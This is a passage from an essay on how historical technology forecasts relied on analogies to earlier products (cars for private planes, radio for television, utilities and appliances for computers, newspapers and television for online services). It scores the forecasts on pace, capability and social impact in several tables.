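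Flying spread mostly because people bought seats rather than aeroplanes. US domestic airlines flew 84 million passenger-miles in 1930 and 1,147 million in 1940, while the average fare fell from 8.3 to 5.1 cents a mile. The light plane in the breakdown cost 12.7 cents a mile at 100 hours a year, or a little over 6 cents per seat with both seats full. Private planes were not used like cars either. In 1940, 48% of the miles they flew were for teaching people to fly, 30% for pleasure and only 10% for their owners' business. The forecasters were therefore wrong about how people would use aircraft, and they also overestimated how fast flying would spread. American Heritage notes that the comparison with cars worked better in Alaska, Nevada, Montana and Wyoming, where distances are long and residents few, and many people did fly themselves to work or to the shops.

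Many forecasts of social change assumed that nearly everyone would own a plane. Enthusiasts expected city workers to live deep in the countryside, and some thought that flight would make society more equal because no business trust could control the sky. In *The Social Effects of Aviation* (1946), the sociologist William Ogburn argued that aviation would slow population growth because families would put buying and running a plane ahead of having children, but American births rose after the war.

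Ogburn usually traced chains of effects from an invention to its users' habits and then to wider changes, according to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*. He enjoyed speculating, for example, about how the tin can might have lowered the birth rate. Such a chain fails if its first step does, and too few families owned an aeroplane for the later effects to follow. In the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Social and Cultural History of Aviation and Spaceflight*, the Smithsonian curator Dominick Pisano nevertheless calls Ogburn a voice of reason and restraint because he started from what ordinary people thought instead of what promoters hoped. Pisano may well be right about the book as a whole, but the population forecast clearly failed.

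### Television predicted from radio

In 1931 a writer in the magazine *Radio Design* complained about "over-enthusiastic televisionists" who thought that television would repeat the "glamorous history" of radio. The writer thought all the signs were that it could not. The passage appears in TV Technology's *On the Verge of*, a collection of bad predictions that gives few references, so its general meaning is more certain than its exact wording.

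The enthusiasts were roughly right about how fast television would spread but badly wrong about when it would start. Americans could readily buy sets from 1947, and half of homes had one eight years later. Radio had taken nine years. Someone in 1931 who expected television to start at once and spread as radio had would have forecast that half of homes would own a set by 1940, fifteen years too early. Radio was therefore a good guide to the slope $b$ of television's S-curve but not to its midpoint $t_0$.

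Other doubters pointed to the differences between television and radio. Walter Gifford, the president of the American telephone company AT&T, thought in the 1920s that television equipment was too elaborate for the home. A *New York Times* editorial in 1939 argued that viewers had to keep their eyes on the screen and that the average family didn't have time. Television does take more attention, since people can cook or drive while listening to the radio. That didn't stop them from buying television sets, but it is a plausible reason why they kept their radios.

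In April 1949, *Look* magazine declared radio "doomed" and said that television would overtake it within three years, as Fisher records in *Predictions from 1949*. The magazine may have meant audiences, advertising or ownership. If it meant ownership, it was wrong, because fewer than half of American homes had a television set in 1952, while radio had passed that mark long before. It was also wrong that radio was doomed, since stations are still broadcasting. The writers assumed that the new technology would simply replace the old one, as did the people who expected railways to do away with horses.

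British households needed a licence to own a television. In September 1949, the BBC's head, William Haley, sent the Post Office a forecast of how many licences there would be. Terra Media's *UK television licence forecast 1949* compares the forecast with the actual number at the end of March each year.

| Year | Forecast | Actual | Actual ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 250,000 | 343,882 | 1.4 |
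| 1951 | 500,000 | 763,941 | 1.5 |
| 1952 | 800,000 | 1,449,260 | 1.8 |
| 1953 | 1,200,000 | 2,142,452 | 1.8 |
| 1954 | 1,600,000 | 3,248,852 | 2.0 |
| 1955 | 2,000,000 | 4,503,766 | 2.3 |

If Haley meant the end of each calendar year, the gap was even wider. From 1952 his forecast rises by 400,000 a year, while actual growth reached over 1.2 million. Golder and Tellis found the same straight-line mistake in managers' sales forecasts. Haley did say at the time that the number of sets factories could make would depend on the state of the economy. Fisher (2000), in *Take-up of radio and television in the UK*, blames the slow start on shortages of raw materials, with factories limited to 2,000 sets a month in early 1947. Fisher also attributes the same forecasts to the government's Television Advisory Committee in June 1949, but this does not change the size of the error.

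There is no sign that Haley used radio as a guide, and he might have done better if he had. Fisher compared radio and television from their launches, which he dates to 1922 and 1947, and found that television took seven years to reach the level radio had reached at the same age. A forecaster who copied radio's curve in 1949 would therefore have forecast too high a number for the first few years and been about right by 1953 or 1954, when Haley's forecast was only about half the actual number.

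Forecasters also used price. Television Digest (1948) reported a prediction by General Electric's head of electronics sales that the average price of an American television set would fall from $575 in 1947 to $150 in 1952. By then, he expected 13.5 million sets to be in use, enough for nearly a third of households. The forecast can't have been far too low, because half of homes did not have a set until 1955. It was also easier to check than an analogy, since anyone could see within a year whether prices were falling as he expected.

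### Picturephones and mobile phones

Two forecasts involving AT&T overestimated one successor to the ordinary telephone and underestimated another. In the 1960s the company introduced the Picturephone, which let callers see each other. It reportedly expected a million to be in use by 1980, but almost none were.

The telephone's slow adoption should have made AT&T cautious about the Picturephone. The telephone took nearly seventy years to reach half of American homes. Sheth and Sisodia, two marketing professors writing in the mid-1990s, noted that it took 38 years to reach its first 10 million customers. Few people had much reason to own a telephone until others had one, and the same was true of the Picturephone, whose owners could see only other owners. AT&T was in effect expecting the Picturephone to match the telephone's eventual popularity without its slow start. A mobile phone, by contrast,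 could call every existing telephone from the day it went on sale.

Video calls eventually became common, mostly through software on computers and phones that people had bought for other reasons. Carey and Elton still classed the video telephone as a new medium in *When Media Are New*, decades after the Picturephone's launch. A forecaster could thus have been right that people would want to see each other but wrong about the product they would use.

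A forecast of 900,000 mobile phone subscribers by 2000 is usually attributed to the consultants McKinsey. AT&T left the mobile market partly because of this forecast. It returned about a decade later by acquiring McCaw Communications, at an overall cost of $16 billion.

Accounts disagree about who forecast 900,000 cellular subscribers and whether the figure covered the United States or the world. Sheth and Sisodia, in the earliest account, attribute it to Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, and say it meant US users. *The Development of Cellular Phones*, an encyclopedia article, also gives it as a US figure and attributes it to AT&T in 1983. *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market*, from the newsletter So What?, describes it as McKinsey's estimate of the global market, and Carey and Elton give it as a worldwide figure in one of their two versions. No original document seems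 to be public. McKinsey may have produced the number and AT&T adopted it, in which case both attributions would be correct.

The forecast was probably national, since the accounts closest to the event describe it that way and a national figure fits what others expected of the American market. According to the trade publication RCR Wireless, many early estimates put the number of US subscribers in 1990 at under a million. Time's *In 1980, Motorola Had No Idea Where the Phone Market Would Be* reports that Motorola projected in 1980 that ten major US markets would account for 207,399 phones in 2000. It isn't clear whether that meant sales or subscribers. If those ten markets had only a fifth of the country's 109 million users in 2000, Motorola's figure was still about 100 times too low. By comparison, 900,000 for the whole country does not look unusually pessimistic.

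If the forecast was national, it was too low by a factor of about 120. Commercial service began in October 1983 and passed a million subscribers in less than four years, so subscriber numbers had already exceeded the forecast for 2000 by 1987. If the forecast was worldwide, it was already too low by a factor of about 60 at the end of 1994, when there were some 55 million users, according to Kelly's *Forecasting the mobile communications market*.

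These low forecasts were most likely based on the car phone. AT&T had connected telephones in vehicles since 1946, and American Heritage's *Cell Phone Revolution* describes a service with three to six radio channels, constant busy signals and expensive, bulky equipment. Waiting lists grew wherever it was available. A forecaster who looked only at subscriber numbers would have underestimated demand, because the shortage of channels kept those numbers low. The 1980 magazine article that printed Motorola's figures still predicted that car phones would make up most of the market, although it allowed that pocket phones could matter if they ever worked indoors. *So What?* reports that McKinsey worried about heavy handsets and poor batteries, which were real but temporary faults.

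Prices then fell as more people bought phones for personal use. Sheth and Sisodia put the typical American subscriber's monthly bill at $197 in 1985 and about $70 roughly a decade later. Business users bought 71% of the phones sold in the United States in 1988, but by 1994 personal users slightly outnumbered them. The forecasters had judged the phone as a tool for executives, before families began buying it.

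Kelly, an analyst at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, wrote in about 1996 that equipment makers, operators and consultants had underestimated the market for a decade. He thought some of the error was understandable caution, but he also found that growth had not followed a single S-curve. In almost every country it slowed and then, from about 1993, sped up again, because of digital networks in Germany, new competitors and lower charges in the Philippines, and a shift to ordinary households in Sweden. A forecaster who applied one smooth curve from an earlier product would have mistaken the slowdown for a sign that the market was nearly saturated.

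At least one earlier product, the video recorder, would have been a good guide to how quickly mobile phones spread. Sheth and Sisodia note that both took nine years to reach 10 million customers, while fax machines took 22 and cable television 25. But a forecaster in 1983 had no obvious reason to choose the video recorder over the fax machine for comparison.

### Scores by pace, capability and social impact

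Forecasts that started from a popular product, such as the car or the telephone, were mostly too high. Those that probably started from the car phone were far too low, because a shortage of channels had limited the number of car phones in use. Forecasters rarely made clear predictions about capability or social impact, and a dash marks each outcome without one. Haley's forecast involved no known analogy and is included for comparison.

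| Forecast | Source | Pace | Capability | Social impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parlin, about 1930: 250,000 private planes in ten years | Car | Too high | – | – |
| Popular forecasts to 1945: the plane as the family's next car | Car | Too high | Error of kind | Too high |
| Ogburn, 1946: families choose planes over children | Car | Too high | – | Too high |
| Television enthusiasts, 1931: radio's history will repeat itself | Radio | Right speed, but far too early | – | – |
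| *Look*, 1949: television overtakes a doomed radio in three years | Radio, as the product to be replaced | Too high on ownership | – | Too high |
| Haley, 1949: 2 million British licences in 1955 | None known | Too low | – | – |
| AT&T: a million Picturephones by 1980 | Telephone | Too high | – | – |
| Motorola, 1980: 207,399 phones in ten US markets in 2000 | Probably the car phone | Too low | – | – |
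| McKinsey or Bell Labs, 1980s: 900,000 mobile subscribers by 2000 | Probably the car phone | Too low | Too low, if the reported doubts about handsets are accurate | – |

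## Computers predicted from calculators, utilities and home appliances

In the 1940s, even the people who built electronic computers did not know what they would mostly be used for. Forecasters who misjudged the mobile phone at least knew that it would do the job of an ordinary telephone. Over the next forty years, people compared the computer to a calculating machine, then to a public utility, and then to a home appliance.

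### The calculating machine

Before the 1940s a computer was a person, often a woman, who did calculations for scientists with a desk calculator, a pencil and written instructions. A historian of computing interviewed by the Boston public broadcaster WGBH argues that the first electronic computers were attempts to mechanise the work of a whole room of these people. Thomas Watson Sr., president of the office-machine company IBM, insisted on calling one early model a "calculator". According to MIT Technology Review's *What if computer history were a romantic comedy?*, he feared that the word "computer" would make people think of lost jobs.

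People who saw the computer as a fast calculator could estimate demand from the amount of calculating already being done. One historian estimates that ENIAC, finished at the University of Pennsylvania at the end of the Second World War, could have done in a week what every human computing office in the United States did in six months. It was therefore reasonable for Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist and head of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, to think it very possible in 1946 that one machine would be enough for the whole country, a remark quoted in Sciencebase's *Predictive text* (2015). According to a *Business Week* article cited in History of Computer Communications' *The Entrance of IBM*, the prevailing opinion in 1950 was that eight or ten computers would satisfy everyone.

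The arithmetic was reasonable, but it assumed the amount of calculation would stay the same. Much of the later demand came from payrolls, stock records and other work that scientists would hardly have called calculation. Businesses kept these records on punched cards, one for each employee or item, and clerks carried the decks from a sorting machine to an adding machine to a printer. ENIAC's designers, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, tried to sell companies a computer called UNIVAC by arguing that, with the right program, it could do the work of the whole punched-card room. Watson Sr.'s son later wrote that his father thought punched-card machines and giant computers belonged in separate realms.

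The sceptics also pointed out that vacuum tubes burned out constantly, that the machines needed a great deal of space and power, and that hardly anyone could program them. Engineers made the tubes reliable enough, but the lack of programmers held back sales of the early UNIVACs, as the sceptics had predicted. Even so, people bought more computers than they had expected.

*Predicting the market evolution of computers* (Schnaars and Carvalho, 2004) reviewed forecasts of the computer's prospects published from the mid-1940s to 1964 to test whether they had mostly been too low or too high. It found that experts failed to foresee the computer's importance only before 1950. Expectations then soared, and the forecasters escaped embarrassment only because sales soared too. IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be* summarises Schnaars and Carvalho's three phases as a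 pessimistic 1940s, a wildly optimistic 1950s and a realistic period from 1958.

This is limited evidence for optimism, because the study follows one technology and ends in the year when the computer had become an unequivocal success. Similar hopes for a product that failed would have looked foolish. The published record probably also leans towards people with something to sell. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* describes consultants of the early 1950s assuring executives that computers would outdo people at a range of business tasks. Thomas Haigh's *Chromium Plated Tabulator* compares those promises with the work companies actually gave the machines, which still relied heavily on punched cards. The optimists predicted sales more accurately than how quickly computers would change the way firms worked.

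Numerical forecasts from the 1950s are rarer than enthusiastic statements about computers. In 1957 Edmund Berkeley, the editor of *Computers and Automation*, sent a questionnaire to about 2,200 subscribers. From roughly 200 replies, he estimated that computer sales would total $400 million to $750 million over about five years, according to Ptak. The range could easily have been wider, since only 9% of those surveyed replied and all of them were readers of a computer magazine.

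### The five computers

The biographical page *Watson Sr* calls the remark often attributed to Watson Sr. in 1943, that there was a world market for about five computers, probably apocryphal. According to an IBM explanation that Shapiro printed in *The Yale Book of Quotations* and gives in *Our Daily Bleg*, the remark is a garbled version of something said at IBM's stockholders' meeting on 28 April 1953 about a single model, the IBM 701.

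Two IBM employees proposed the 701 during the Korean War and thought they could find customers for thirty. Costs then rose so much that IBM had to roughly double the monthly rent. Thomas Watson Jr. told the stockholders that IBM had taken its plan to some 20 likely customers, expecting five orders, and had come home with 18. *Watson Jr* reproduces his words. The legend therefore has a real forecast behind it, but that forecast covered about 20 customers for one expensive machine, not the whole world. It was too low by a factor of 3.6, and Watson Jr. told the story because it had been wrong.

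### The computer as a public utility

In the 1960s few people could afford to own a computer, so the important forecasts were mostly about how people would get access to one. Programmers had developed time-sharing, in which one large machine switched between many users so quickly that each seemed to have it to herself. In 1961 the computer scientist John McCarthy told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that computing might someday be organised as a public utility, like the telephone system.

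The comparison with electricity rested on a serious economic argument. Factories had saved money by buying power from large stations, and computers seemed to offer even greater economies of scale. The computer scientist Herbert Grosch had proposed that a machine's power rises with the square of its cost. If ten firms that each spent $100,000 a year on a computer pooled their money, their $1 million machine would have a hundred times the power of each small one, and every firm would get ten times as much computing for the same price. If the rule held, it made little sense for a small firm, let alone a family, to own a computer.

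In *The Atlantic* in 1964, Martin Greenberger of MIT suggested that an online computer service sold by an "information utility" might be as commonplace by 2000 as telephone service was then, when around four in five American homes had a telephone. He expected people to shop from a terminal at home and to consult libraries from their desks. In 2000 the Census Bureau found that about 42% of homes had internet access, so he overestimated how quickly the service would spread, though not absurdly. His list of uses was very good, but he was much less accurate about who would supply the computing. He expected customers to use terminals connected to somebody else's computer, while most people who shopped online in 2000 did it from a computer they owned.

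Time-sharing did become a business worth billions of dollars by the late 1970s. Then the microprocessor, which put a computer's central circuits on one chip, let manufacturers make small computers by the million. A dollar soon bought more computing in a small machine than in a large one, the reverse of Grosch's rule. An owner could also leave a personal computer running all day without paying by the hour or for a telephone line.

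People went on buying information from a distance. Friedrich (1983), in *The Computer Moves In*, *Time*'s cover story on the computer, counted 1,450 databases that Americans could dial into, at prices from under $10 to $300 an hour. A lawyer in an Iowa town without a law library paid $425 a month for one that held court cases. He needed someone to keep the cases up to date, though he didn't need anyone else's computer for arithmetic.

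Ken Olsen, the head of Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), had good commercial reasons to believe in shared machines, because DEC sold minicomputers, which a department's staff typically used together through terminals. He is famous for supposedly telling the World Future Society in 1977 that no individual had any reason to have a computer at home. The quotation researcher O'Toole (2016), in *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote*, traced the remark to a 1984 book of bad predictions, *The Experts Speak*, whose compilers got it from a 1982 interview with David Ahl. Shapiro found no record of it from 1977.

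Ahl had once asked DEC at a meeting to market a personal computer, but the plan died without Olsen's support. In a history of the industry published in 1984, Ahl recalled Olsen saying at that meeting that he saw no reason for anyone to want a computer in the home. Olsen said in 2000 that he had objected to a central computer that ran the whole household. He said that someone who took food from the refrigerator at night shouldn't have to enter it into the computer to avoid upsetting its meal plans. Snopes accepts this explanation and classes the quotation as a legend.

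Both men had reasons to remember it as they did. Olsen's explanation would fit a talk to futurists, but it fits badly with a meeting about whether to sell small computers, so Ahl may well have heard something close to what he reported. Another Olsen forecast, from a 1983 issue of *Business Week*, is easier to judge, although O'Toole, who found it, had seen only a search-engine snippet. Olsen predicted that the personal computer would "fall flat on its face in business" because users wanted to share files and have more than one person on the system. Companies did want that, and they got it by connecting personal computers in networks. Olsen had spotted a real fault but assumed it was permanent, much as McKinsey reportedly did with the weight of early mobile phones.

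Part of the utility forecast eventually came true with cloud computing. In 2006 Amazon began renting storage and processing power to anyone with a credit card and charging for the amount used. Large data centres are cheaper to run per unit of computing than most firms' own server rooms, for some of the same reasons that large power stations were cheaper. McCarthy, who had avoided giving a date, was largely right about the structure of the industry, though it took more than forty years to develop.

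The comparison with electricity still fails in two ways. A lamp works the same whichever power station supplies it, but moving a company's software from one cloud provider to another can take months of work. Customers' equipment also didn't become simpler. People usually use cloud services from a phone or laptop far more powerful than the shared machines of the 1960s, whereas a forecaster reasoning from the light bulb would have expected cheap terminals with no computing power of their own.

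### The computer as a home appliance

According to Fourmilab, which hosts a history of the software company Autodesk, almost everyone in the industry expected every home to have a computer for writing, shopping and banking, and expected the impact to be as large as that of the car, the television or the telephone. All the main companies planned on it. Friedrich wrote that America's love affairs with the car and the television set were turning into a passion for the personal computer.

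*Time* commissioned a telephone poll of 1,019 registered voters in December 1982. Nearly 80% expected home computers to be as common as television sets or dishwashers in the fairly near future. This prediction is hard to score because the question gave no date and combined television sets, which nearly all American homes had, with dishwashers, which fewer than half had.

Other forecasts gave dates. In a 1983 magazine article, *The Coming Year The Predictions Of Industry Leaders*, a forecaster named Cavalier expected at least 29 million computers in American homes and offices by 1986, which the magazine described as nearly enough for half the country's families to have one. Actual ownership grew much more slowly. The figures below come from the Census Bureau, except the 1983 figure, which Baer compiled from industry sources in *Information Technologies in the Home*, part of a 1985 National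 Academies volume.

| Year | Share of US households with a computer |
|---|---|
| 1983 | 9% |
| 1984 | 8.2% |
| 1989 | 15% |
| 1993 | about 23% |
| 1997 | about 37% |
| 2000 | 51% |

If the share grew evenly between the surveys of 1984 and 1989, about 11% of households had a computer in 1986. Cavalier's total may still have been quite good. By 1989 there was roughly one computer for every five Americans, or about 50 million, according to COMPUTE!'s *My View* (1989), a newspaper columnist's article in a computer magazine, and more than 10 million were selling each year. The magazine overestimated the home market because it compared a count of machines in homes and offices with the number of families. Friedrich's own estimate was that as many as 80 million personal computers might be in use by the end of the century. That was almost certainly too low, since about 54 million homes had at least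 one in 2000 and offices had many more.

Sales figures were also misleading. The apparent fall in household ownership from 9% to 8.2% is probably an effect of measurement, because industry estimates often counted machines sold, while the Census Bureau asked households what they had. By the end of 1983, according to the market researchers Baer cites, companies had sold 7.85 million computers to American homes since 1980. A year later the Census Bureau counted 6.98 million households with a computer. Some homes had two, and others had presumably thrown theirs out. Only 53% of adults in homes with a computer used it, according to Current Population Reports (1988). Sales outpaced ownership again around 1995, when TWICE, a trade magazine for electronics retailers, reported that three years' sales would have covered nearly 20% of households but had raised ownership by only a few percentage points.

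### Why games and household budgets were poor guides

An appliance has a particular job, so forecasters asked what job the home computer would do. In 1983 the Yankee Group, a market research firm, put this question to people who had bought a home computer and people who were considering one. Baer reprints their answers.

| Use | People interested in buying | People who had bought |
|---|---|---|
| Home budgeting and management | 53% | 27% |
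| Education and learning | 39% | 41% |
| Games and entertainment | 21% | 41% |
| Programming | 12% | 35% |
| Word processing and writing | 8% | 10% |
| Accessing information | 7% | 4% |

Home budgeting probably appealed to prospective buyers because it was a chore they already had and it involved numbers. But a family pays only a few dozen bills a month, and a pencil does the job almost as well. Baer observed that few people yet used their computers very effectively for budgeting or taxes. Accessing information, which would later become one of the main reasons to own a computer, came near the bottom of both lists. Only 7% of the home computers sold in 1983 had a modem, which connects a computer to a telephone line, so most owners had no way to try it.

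Games were a lasting use of home computers but an unreliable guide to demand for them. The Software Publishers Association reported that recreation made up 57% of consumer software sales in 1988, five years after Friedrich had called the video game the least significant part of the computer revolution. In 1983, 3.5 million of the 5.1 million home computers sold were cheap, low-end machines, which people bought mainly to play games and learn about computers. Estimated sales of these machines fell to under 700,000 in 1984, while sales of more capable ones more than doubled. A quarter of homes already had a games console by 1983, so a family that only wanted to play games had little need for a computer. A forecast based on the 1983 boom would have been far too high, while one based on the slump that followed would have missed the growth in more capable machines. D'Ignazio (1985) described commentators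 who had begun calling the home computer revolution a fluke because, unlike a telephone or a toaster oven, a computer had no compelling use.

Usefulness for work was a sounder basis for forecasting home computing than recipes or household accounts. For *Software and Services for Computers in the Home* (1984), INPUT interviewed 60 people who had a computer at home, nearly all managers and professionals. Word processors, spreadsheets and similar programs accounted for almost half of their home use, and 92% also used a small computer at work. Personal finance and shopping seemed to be by-products of having the machine rather than reasons for buying it. INPUT left out games and education, looked at computers that cost over $1,000 and said that its sample was not statistically valid, so the proportions mean little for ordinary families. Still, it predicted that usefulness for work would be the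 main reason to buy in the near future.

Juliussen (1984), in *Personal computers in 1990*, was largely right about how people would use home computers but expected those uses too soon. Writing about projections by the research firm Future Computing, he expected home banking, electronic mail and videotex to turn the home computer from something people wanted in 1984 into something they needed by 1990. Videotex fell far short of expectations, but people did eventually bank and send email from home, mostly about a decade later and over the internet.

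Baer made fewer numerical forecasts and did better. He expected videotex to remain a niche for several years. He also compared the microprocessor with the small electric motor. After the Second World War, these motors had become cheap enough for middle-class homes to own dozens, in blenders, hair dryers and toothbrushes, though nobody thought of the home as full of motors. Microprocessors were spreading into ovens and washing machines in the same way, whether or not the family bought a computer. Because the analogy started from a component instead of an appliance, Baer didn't have to guess a single use. He was less successful with cleaning robots, which he thought possible in the 1990s. They went on general sale in the early 2000s, held back largely by the sensors, as he had predicted.

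### Working from the electronic cottage

The most ambitious social forecast was that the home computer would move work out of the office and into the home. In 1980 the futurist Alvin Toffler imagined an "electronic cottage", where families would work, learn and relax around a computer, as they had worked at home before factories. Friedrich quoted a Chicago banker who thought the only question was when this would happen. Another futurist, Jack Nilles, estimated that a home computer would soon pay for itself through savings on commuting and office rent.

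By 1984 Nilles put the number of Americans who telecommuted at between 20,000 and 100,000. Baer blamed the forecasts' errors on two assumptions. Some forecasters had expected petrol prices to keep rising as they had in the 1973–74 oil crisis, and others had expected people to work either entirely at home or entirely at the office. More than 100 reporters at the *Los Angeles Times* regularly wrote stories using portable or home computers, but all still wanted a desk in the newsroom. At the computer company Control Data, some of the 50 employees who worked away from the office felt so isolated that the firm began inviting them in every week for lunch and meetings.

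Baer therefore predicted a modest effect on work at home over the next decade and a potentially significant one in the long run. That was about right, although people didn't learn how much office work they could do from home until the 2020 pandemic. He also expected home networks and electronic banking and shopping to change chores significantly within ten years, but that took longer.

Disappointment with personal computers also led to poor forecasts. In October 1991 the futurist Paul Saffo suggested in *The New York Times* that the personal computer might turn out like the horseless carriage, with more effect on people's expectations than on their lives. Users had dreamed of electronic cottages and "settled for word processors and spreadsheets instead", he wrote, in a passage preserved by Elon University. This was a fair description of the 1980s, but it greatly underestimated the computer's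 later effects. The analogy was also an odd one, because the car had changed daily life a great deal.

### Scores for the computer forecasts

Where a forecaster named the right use but expected it too soon, the error counts against pace and not against capability.

| Forecast | Source | Pace | Capability | Social impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin, 1946: one machine might be enough for Britain | Human and mechanical calculators | Too low | – | – |
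| Prevailing opinion, 1950: eight or ten machines, mostly for science | Scientific calculators | Too low | Error of kind | – |
| Watson Jr., early 1950s: five orders for the IBM 701 | None known | Too low | – | – |
| McCarthy, 1961: computing may someday be a public utility | Telephone system | – | About right for firms | – |
| Greenberger, 1964: online services as common by 2000 as telephones were in 1964 | Public utilities | Too high | About right on uses, wrong on ownership | – |
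| Toffler, 1980: the electronic cottage | Home workshops before factories | – | – | Too high |
| *Time* poll, 1982: soon as common as televisions or dishwashers | Home appliances | Too high | – | – |
| *The Coming Year*, 1983: computers for nearly half of families by 1986 | None stated | Too high for homes | – | – |
| Olsen, 1983: the personal computer will fail in business | Shared minicomputer | Too low | Too low | – |
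| Juliussen, 1984: banking and e-mail make the home computer a need by 1990 | None stated | Too high | About right | – |
| Baer, 1985: microprocessors spread through household goods | Small electric motor | About right | About right | – |
| Baer, 1985: a modest effect on work at home for a decade, perhaps a significant one later | None stated | – | – | About right |
| Saffo, 1991: more effect on expectations than on lives | Horseless carriage | – | – | Too low |

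## The internet predicted from television, the telephone and the fax machine

A home computer connected to a network was even harder to classify than one without a connection. It could work like a newspaper, a television set, a telephone or a fax machine, depending on what people sent over the line. Companies that compared it to newspapers or television planned for an audience and spent heavily on things to read and watch. People who compared it to the post or the telephone expected customers mainly to want to communicate with one another.

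### Videotex as a newspaper on a screen

Videotex began in Britain because the Post Office, which ran the country's telephones, wanted more traffic on its lines. It had counted on video calls to provide some. When the Picturephone failed in America, the Post Office took up Sam Fedida's design for a service in which customers would telephone a central computer and read pages of text on their television sets. Other firms would write the pages and set a price for each, and the Post Office would keep a share. The service, called Prestel, opened in London in 1979. At first customers could send only ready-made messages, such as a note that they would be late.

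Prestel was awkward to use at home because it tied up both the telephone and the television. British homes often had a single telephone fixed to the wall near the front door, while the television was in the sitting room. According to *When Media Are New*, customers paid £8 to £10 a month to rent the equipment, plus charges for the call, the time they spent connected and the pages they read. Teletext, which came free with the television signal, already gave people news headlines, weather forecasts and sports results. Businesses accounted for about 90% of Prestel's use in the early 1980s. Researchers found that customers wanted to communicate with other people through the service, and Prestel later added e-mail.

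The newspaper publisher Knight Ridder opened Viewtron with AT&T in southern Florida in 1983, and another publisher, Times Mirror, opened Gateway in southern California the next year. Both started as electronic newspapers with other services attached. Viewtron's customers used e-mail and chat more than anything else, and an auction called Bidquick was surprisingly popular. But customers had to rent or buy a terminal that did nothing else, priced at $900 and later $600. Viewtron had cost the partners more than $50 million when they closed it in 1986, and Gateway closed in the same month.

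The six forecasts that Carey and Elton collected had a median of about 9 million American households by 1990, and they were too high by factors of 7 to 20 or more. In 1990 about 23 million households had a personal computer, and 15% of those computers had a modem, so only about 3.5 million homes could have connected without a special terminal. That is less than half the median forecast, and AT&T sold only a few thousand terminals.

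Much of the error came from comparing videotex with existing businesses. Some forecasters assumed that it would win a share of the total that consumers spent on gathering information. Database companies charged businesses about $100 an hour and reasoned that families would consider $12 an hour in the evening a bargain. But few families had specific questions whose answers were worth the money, as businesses did.

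These forecasters would have been wrong about the service even if they had guessed the number of customers correctly, because they thought of it as a way to sell information. America Online (AOL), which emphasised e-mail and chat and aimed at people who knew little about computers, had 5 million American subscribers by 1996. Messaging may not have been the only reason it succeeded, since many more homes had computers by then and AOL posted tens of millions of free trial disks. But Viewtron, Prestel and AOL all found that their customers preferred messaging to information.

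From 1983 the French government gave a Minitel terminal, worth $167, to households that agreed to do without a paper telephone directory, and it had distributed 5 million by early 1990. The subsidy came to more than $1 billion. The service offered banking, news and travel booking, and its erotic chat rooms were particularly popular. But the average terminal was in use for less than three minutes a day, and a tenth of the terminals accounted for half the use. A forecaster could have correctly predicted how many French homes would have a terminal and still have greatly overestimated how much they would use it.

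Publishers kept the newspaper as their model when they moved to the web in the mid-1990s. Many put articles online only after the paper had come out, and restricted readers' comments because they thought of them as letters to the editor. American news magazines did not begin to break stories online until January 1998, when *Newsweek* published its report on Monica Lewinsky on the web before the printed issue appeared. Most publishers also expected readers to pay for online subscriptions, as they did for print, and had to drop the idea, though a few specialised titles, such as *The Wall Street Journal*, did sell them.

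### Interactive television

In the early 1990s, cable and telephone companies expected people to order films, shop, play games and bank on their television sets, using a remote control and a network that the company owned. Time Warner chose a suburb of Orlando, Florida, for the most ambitious trial, the Full Service Network. Tech Monitor reported the company's promise that the network would be working by the end of 1993, reach homes in early 1994 and change the way people used television.

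Time Warner first demonstrated its full-service video network to the public in December 1994. A few months later, Kotelly (1995), in *Time Warner delivers full-service video network*, counted six connected homes. The network reached 62 homes by June 1995 and the planned 4,000 only around the middle of 1996, according to Kim (1999), in *Deconstructing Interactive TV Networks*. Engineers had to create nearly every important part from scratch. Each home needed a terminal that cost about $4,500 and was made from a cable converter and a powerful computer workstation, according to Next TV's *Orlando Revisited*.

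The company never disclosed the total cost. When it announced the end of the trial in April 1997, press reports quoted anonymous estimates of $300 million to $500 million, or $75,000 to $125,000 per home. A sceptical analyst quoted in The Moscow Times' *Infobahn Still a Distant Prospect* had put the cost per home at $15,000, perhaps because he left out development costs. The price of a prototype is a poor guide to the price of a finished service, which Forrester Research estimated in late 1994 at about $1,200 per household, according to Florida Trend's *Business Beat*.

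Even $1,200 was a lot to recover from film rentals. In trials in Denver and northern Virginia, homes bought about three films a month. If each film cost $4, a household would need more than eight years to spend $1,200, and the studios would take a share of that. Those homes bought roughly ten times as many films as the average American home with pay-per-view, but some paid for them by cancelling channels such as HBO, so the companies had mostly moved money within household entertainment budgets.

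The companies learned from the trials what people wanted from a television set. Films on demand were the most popular service in Orlando. In Bell Atlantic's 1996 test of 1,000 homes, customers also preferred films to online shopping, according to American Banker's *Barnett Would Have Continued Pilot Test Of Interactive TV*. AT&T gave interactive television to 50 employees' households in Chicago, where the heaviest users were people who already watched a lot of television, rather than computer enthusiasts, and they still mostly wanted entertainment. Use rose when AT&T added a game to a shopping service or a communication feature to a news service, so people also liked talking to others through a television set.

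Videoway, a cheaper service in Montreal and Quebec City, did much better. It cost less than $10 a month, and subscribers did not have to buy any equipment. Viewers could choose between camera angles at sports matches, play along with quiz shows and pick their own news items. More than 230,000 households subscribed, over a fifth of the cable homes that could get it, and they used it for an average of 13 hours a week. But it took up four channels, and in 1996 the cable company decided it could earn more by using them for something else. Some viewers did want interactive television, and the companies that ran the American trials mostly underestimated its cost.

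In 1995 Bell Atlantic's chief executive, Ray Smith, predicted that within five years viewers would watch programmes when they wanted to instead of when the networks scheduled them. He was largely right about how people would eventually watch television, but he expected the change at least a decade too early. Bell Atlantic had designed its own system in Dover Township, New Jersey, for 384 channels and interactive services, yet by 1997 it had become an ordinary cable network.

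Time Warner used what it had learned in Orlando. Higham reported in *Public's appetite for digital TV gives taste of interactive future* that the company was about to spend $5 billion rebuilding its cable networks and had ordered a million digital boxes at about $400 each, less than a tenth of the price of an Orlando terminal. It later sold films on demand and internet access over the same cables. Shopping, banking and news, which the trials had offered on television, developed on the web instead. Next TV explains that companies making interactive services preferred the internet because its standards were open and anyone could reach it, while a cable company's network was closed. Forecasters who started from television correctly predicted that people would order films on it, but wrongly expected it to be the home's main route to everything else.

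### The case for conversation

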